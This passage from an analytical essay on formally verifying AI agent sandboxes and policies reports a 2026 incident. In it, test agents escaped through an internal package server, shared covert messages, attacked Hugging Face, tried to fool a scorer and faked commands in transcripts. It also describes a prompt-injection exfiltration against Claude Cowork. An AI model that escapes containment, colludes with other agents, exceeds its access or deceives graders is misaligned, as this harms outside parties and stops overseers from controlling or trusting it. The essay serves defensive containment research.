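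Even with perfect effect exclusivity, the agent can do harm within the policy. Suppose a company lets an agent read a folder of invoices and call a tool that sends summaries to the finance department. The agent reads an invoice and sends a summary with a different bank account number, and the department pays a thief. The policy allows both actions because the file is in the workspace, the tool is on the list, and the agent has used only two of its 20 steps. Moon and Varshney restrict their method to properties of actions and events, and exclude the question of whether what an agent writes is truthful or manipulative.

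Operators can prevent some of these harms with a more detailed policy. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes customer-service agents that cancel bookings the airline's rules forbid them to cancel. The tool accepts any well-formed request, so the cancellation succeeds without an error. A list of permitted tools would not prevent this, because the agent needs the cancellation tool for other customers, so the policy has to depend on the details of each booking.

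*Soteria* (2026) checks such conditions across an agent's whole plan before the first step. If $\Sigma$ describes everything that must be true when the plan reaches the cancellation, and $P$ is the condition under which the tool may be used, the checker has to establish

$$\Sigma \Rightarrow P$$

It also checks that the plan cannot get stuck partway and that every possible path through it obeys the policy. This can catch a forbidden cancellation before the agent has booked the replacement flight, for example. But *Soteria* works from written descriptions of what each tool requires and does, so its conclusions about the real bookings are only as reliable as those descriptions.

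A longer policy is also easier to get wrong. *Tether* (2026) addresses this by proving that a detailed policy has simpler properties it was meant to have, such as that data marked secret never reaches the model. For one policy, Lean checked a proof that seven such properties hold after any finite sequence of permitted actions. The proof would fail if a rule contradicted one of these properties, but it would not reveal that the list had left out a property the policy needed.

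Other harms arise because the world changes while the agent acts. The framework in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) carries out an operation only after checking a proof that the operation respects an agreed contract. Suppose the contract requires an account to hold at least 100 euros. A payment of 50 euros from a balance of 160 leaves 110, so the proof succeeds. But if the bank takes a fee of 20 euros at the same moment, the balance drops to 90. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* therefore assumes that its description covers every relevant change during the operation, including those the agent did not cause. A permitted service can break the same kind of assumption if it does more than its description allows, as a package server did in an incident at OpenAI in 2026.

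When no formula can determine whether an action is acceptable, the framework can ask a person. *Agenra* (2026) runs its verified Lean code during the task. Before a tool runs, this code checks the request against the current state of the task and uses up any approval the action needs, so the agent cannot use one approval twice. Text that tools return cannot change the rules. But *Agenra* counts the people who give approvals among its trusted parts, because the code can check only that a reviewer said yes. In the invoice example, a reviewer who doesn't compare the account number with the original invoice would approve the payment to the thief.

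## The permitted package server in OpenAI's 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents' sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach a server inside OpenAI that supplied software packages, and the agents escaped through it.

OpenAI was using ordinary containers, network rules and a package server made by another company, not a formally verified sandbox. The attack is therefore not evidence that any proof failed, but it does show what a proof about such a sandbox would have to cover.

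### The test and its network rules

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a given weakness in a program into a working attack. An agent shows it has succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data the program protects. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it runs such tests with some safeguards switched off, to measure the most a model can do. Two models took part in the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that was trained to be persistent and did most of the work.

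Each agent ran in its own container, with tools such as a shell and Python. Separate network rules blocked it from the public sites where programmers download packages. Instead, it could request packages from Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog that OpenAI ran internally. Some workloads could also read web pages through a centrally controlled cache.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note on the package server, asking other agents for a missing file |
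| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the server |
| 4–6 July | The server fails under the agents' traffic, and OpenAI takes it offline and rebuilds it |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents |

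The agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud service Modal, and stored files in a stranger's account at another company. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a cluster of machines at OpenAI.

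Nobody had asked the agents to do any of this. Many of them had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI says that the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found that the agents' main motive was instead to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already generate the flags without doing the tasks, but believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

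Hundreds of agents attacked a company largely to get around an obstacle that did not exist. This would have been hard to predict from the task, which is a good reason to want guarantees that hold whatever the program inside is trying to do.

### What the permitted service could reach

Write $\mathrm{Direct}(x)$ for the set of places that $x$ can contact without help. For an agent with access only to packages, the situation was

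$$\mathrm{Direct}(\text{agent}) = \{\text{server}\} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{public internet} \subseteq \mathrm{Direct}(\text{server})$$

The server needed its wider access to fetch packages from outside. OpenAI assumed agents could use this access only for that purpose. But the server had flaws that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about, and agents exploited these flaws to make the server contact other places.

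The rule against direct connections seems to have held. On 9 July, one agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, and the agent then got out through the package server. OpenAI now calls such indirect routes "transitive paths". Under Lampson's 1973 transitivity rule, OpenAI would have had to either confine the server as tightly as it confined the agents or have good reason to trust it.

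Whether the agents escaped, in the sense of a containment theorem, depends on what the specification permits. They escaped if it permits only package downloads, but not if it permits any connection to the package server, since they reached the internet through that server. A proof of the looser specification could have remained true throughout the attack on Hugging Face. WaVe's verified network rule for WebAssembly is similarly loose, because it restricts where a module connects but not what it sends. Proving the stricter specification would require verifying the package server as well.

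### Messages between separate sandboxes

OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other as well as from the internet. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them found a shared message board on the package server and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 later took part in the attack.

The server did not keep its users' activity separate. Agents can pass a message even through a simple store of recently used packages. One agent either requests a certain package or doesn't, and another checks whether the server now has a copy. This sends one bit, like the disk that Ann could fill or leave empty. OpenAI's agents had a much faster channel because they could leave whole sentences in files and, after the rebuild, in folder names. To use the folder names this way, they needed only the permissions for installing packages.

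Suppose we had a containment theorem for each agent's sandbox that allowed requests to the server. All 1,200 theorems could be true while the agents planned an attack together. To isolate the agents from one another, we would also have to prove noninterference between every pair.

A very simple server could satisfy this, apart from timing. It would hold a fixed collection of packages, and its reply to each request would depend only on the request and the collection. Nothing one agent did could then change what another saw.

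Sharing information let the agents do things that none could have done alone. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chance of finishing so that others could learn from the results. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them. The next day, after a second agent confirmed a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in.

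The shared server also let information pass from one run to the next. Lampson required that a confined program retain nothing between calls, and giving each run a fresh container partly achieves this. But the server kept what earlier agents had left there. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found key material from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator control of the server.

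Training may also have linked the runs. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using the earlier message board, and it reports that training reinforced the use of improvised channels. It thinks this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the model during the test. If so, rebuilding the server removed the old messages but left the tendency to use improvised channels in the model's weights. A network rule does not block this route, because the developers themselves carry the results of one run into the next when they update the model.

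### Poor configuration or inadequate sandboxes

*The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar article by the chief executive of Coder, argues that the incident would have gone very differently in a properly configured sandbox with access controls and separated privileges. Coder sells software development environments, so its chief executive has a commercial interest in this view.

Many of OpenAI's workloads shared one set of credentials for the package server. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them.

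The cryptographer Matthew Green also criticizes OpenAI, though he says in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that he is mostly trying to referee other people's arguments. He points out that an internal team saw an agent posting to the message board in late May and did nothing, and that OpenAI rebuilt the server in July without fixing a weeks-old flaw in its Linux kernel. But he also stresses that the agents got out by chaining together previously unknown flaws, and that Anthropic and Google have had incidents of their own. He calls the package server the agents' only permitted way onto the network, which is slightly too strong because some workloads in the earlier incidents also had the web cache.

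Others think standard sandboxes are no longer good enough, however carefully they are configured. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who concluded from experiments with GPT 5.6-Cyber that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent skilled at hacking. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens says that researchers had long warned of such escapes and that sandbox mechanisms need to be stronger. He adds that the companies' accounts are hard to fully verify because the public does not really know the details.

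Configuration determines how much an attacker gains from a flaw. If the server had held a fixed set of packages and had no connection to the outside, taking it over would not by itself have given the agents internet access. The configuration view is therefore more convincing for the route they took. But good configuration could not have removed flaws that nobody knew about, and the agents found a new route out within about two days of the rebuild. The configuration view is also less reassuring about the next incident, because agents that can find unknown flaws in a package server may find them in a firewall or a virtual machine too.

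### Cutting the network altogether

The safest response would be to disconnect the test from every other system. Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali had proposed something like this the year before. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) describes their design, Guillotine, as a *hypervisor*, the software that runs virtual machines. It would hold a powerful AI model on hardware with no network connection and have fail-safes modelled on those of nuclear power plants.

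Such a test cannot reach another company's servers through a forgotten route. The danger of tests affecting outsiders extends beyond OpenAI. According to the Harvard Gazette, the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents in its security tests had created fake online personas to gain improper access to real people and companies.

The main drawback of a disconnected sandbox is that it makes the test less realistic. Hackers look up documentation, download tools and adapt other people's code. If an agent fails a task without a connection, the testers may not know whether it lacked the skill or only a package it could easily have downloaded. Underestimating a model is also dangerous, because OpenAI uses these results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

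Disconnecting an agent can also make its task impossible by accident. In May, OpenAI gave one agent a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive, which the agent's network rules blocked. The agent kept looking for a way to finish and eventually tried to break through the package server. Stricter isolation would make more tasks impossible unless the designers checked that the agent could reach the files each one needed.

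Designers can avoid much of the drawback by copying what the agents need into each sandbox beforehand. A private, read-only set of packages gives an agent no server to attack and no place to leave messages for others. The designers have to guess which packages it will need, and the copies take up storage and go out of date. These problems seem minor for a test of whether an agent can attack a given program. The approach would not work for a test of how well an agent uses the live web.

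Immediately after the incident, OpenAI blocked all outbound connections from these workloads and removed the package server. Its new rules deny high-risk workloads any internet access, direct or indirect, except through a cached service when a particular task needs one. Two independent layers of network controls are supposed to enforce this, and OpenAI will keep using its own models to search for ways through them. Green reports that in September OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent used DNS, the system that looks up website addresses, to reach an outside chatbot.

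Even a fully disconnected test produces a record that the testers read. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had worked out how to run one command while making it look as though they had run another. About 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined contained such substitutions, all apparently small trials. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered results in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received, unless those transcripts came from a different record. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people, but people would also rely on the record when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

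### The compromise in deployed products

An agent that works for customers usually needs their files and often a network connection. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, written before the July attack, describes three compromises:

- On the claude.ai website, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. It can do little damage there, but it cannot reach the files on the user's computer either.
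- Claude Code, a programming agent, runs on the user's own machine. By default its sandbox lets it read files and change those in the workspace, but blocks the network.
- Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine that can see only the folders the user has chosen and connect only to approved addresses.

Anthropic added the sandbox to Claude Code because asking permission for each action had worked badly. Users approved about 93 per cent of requests and paid less attention the more they saw. The sandbox cut the number of requests by 84 per cent.

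Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers, so its list of approved addresses included them. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The filter let the data through because the destination was on the list. Unlike OpenAI's package server, Anthropic's servers were working as designed, but they offered functions that the designers of the list had not considered.

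Anthropic concluded that approving an address grants access to every function available there. It now uses a filter that blocks requests to its servers unless they carry the credentials issued to that virtual machine. This blocks access to the attacker's account while keeping Cowork connected. Isolation also had a drawback that Anthropic had not expected, because customers' security software could no longer monitor the agent inside the virtual machine.

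OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, also has network access turned off by default. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges that this blocks legitimate downloads as well as leaks, and warns that an agent can still do harm without a connection. For example, it could tamper with a code-formatting tool stored in the project folder, where it has permission to write. The next time the user saved a file, the editor might run that tool outside the sandbox.
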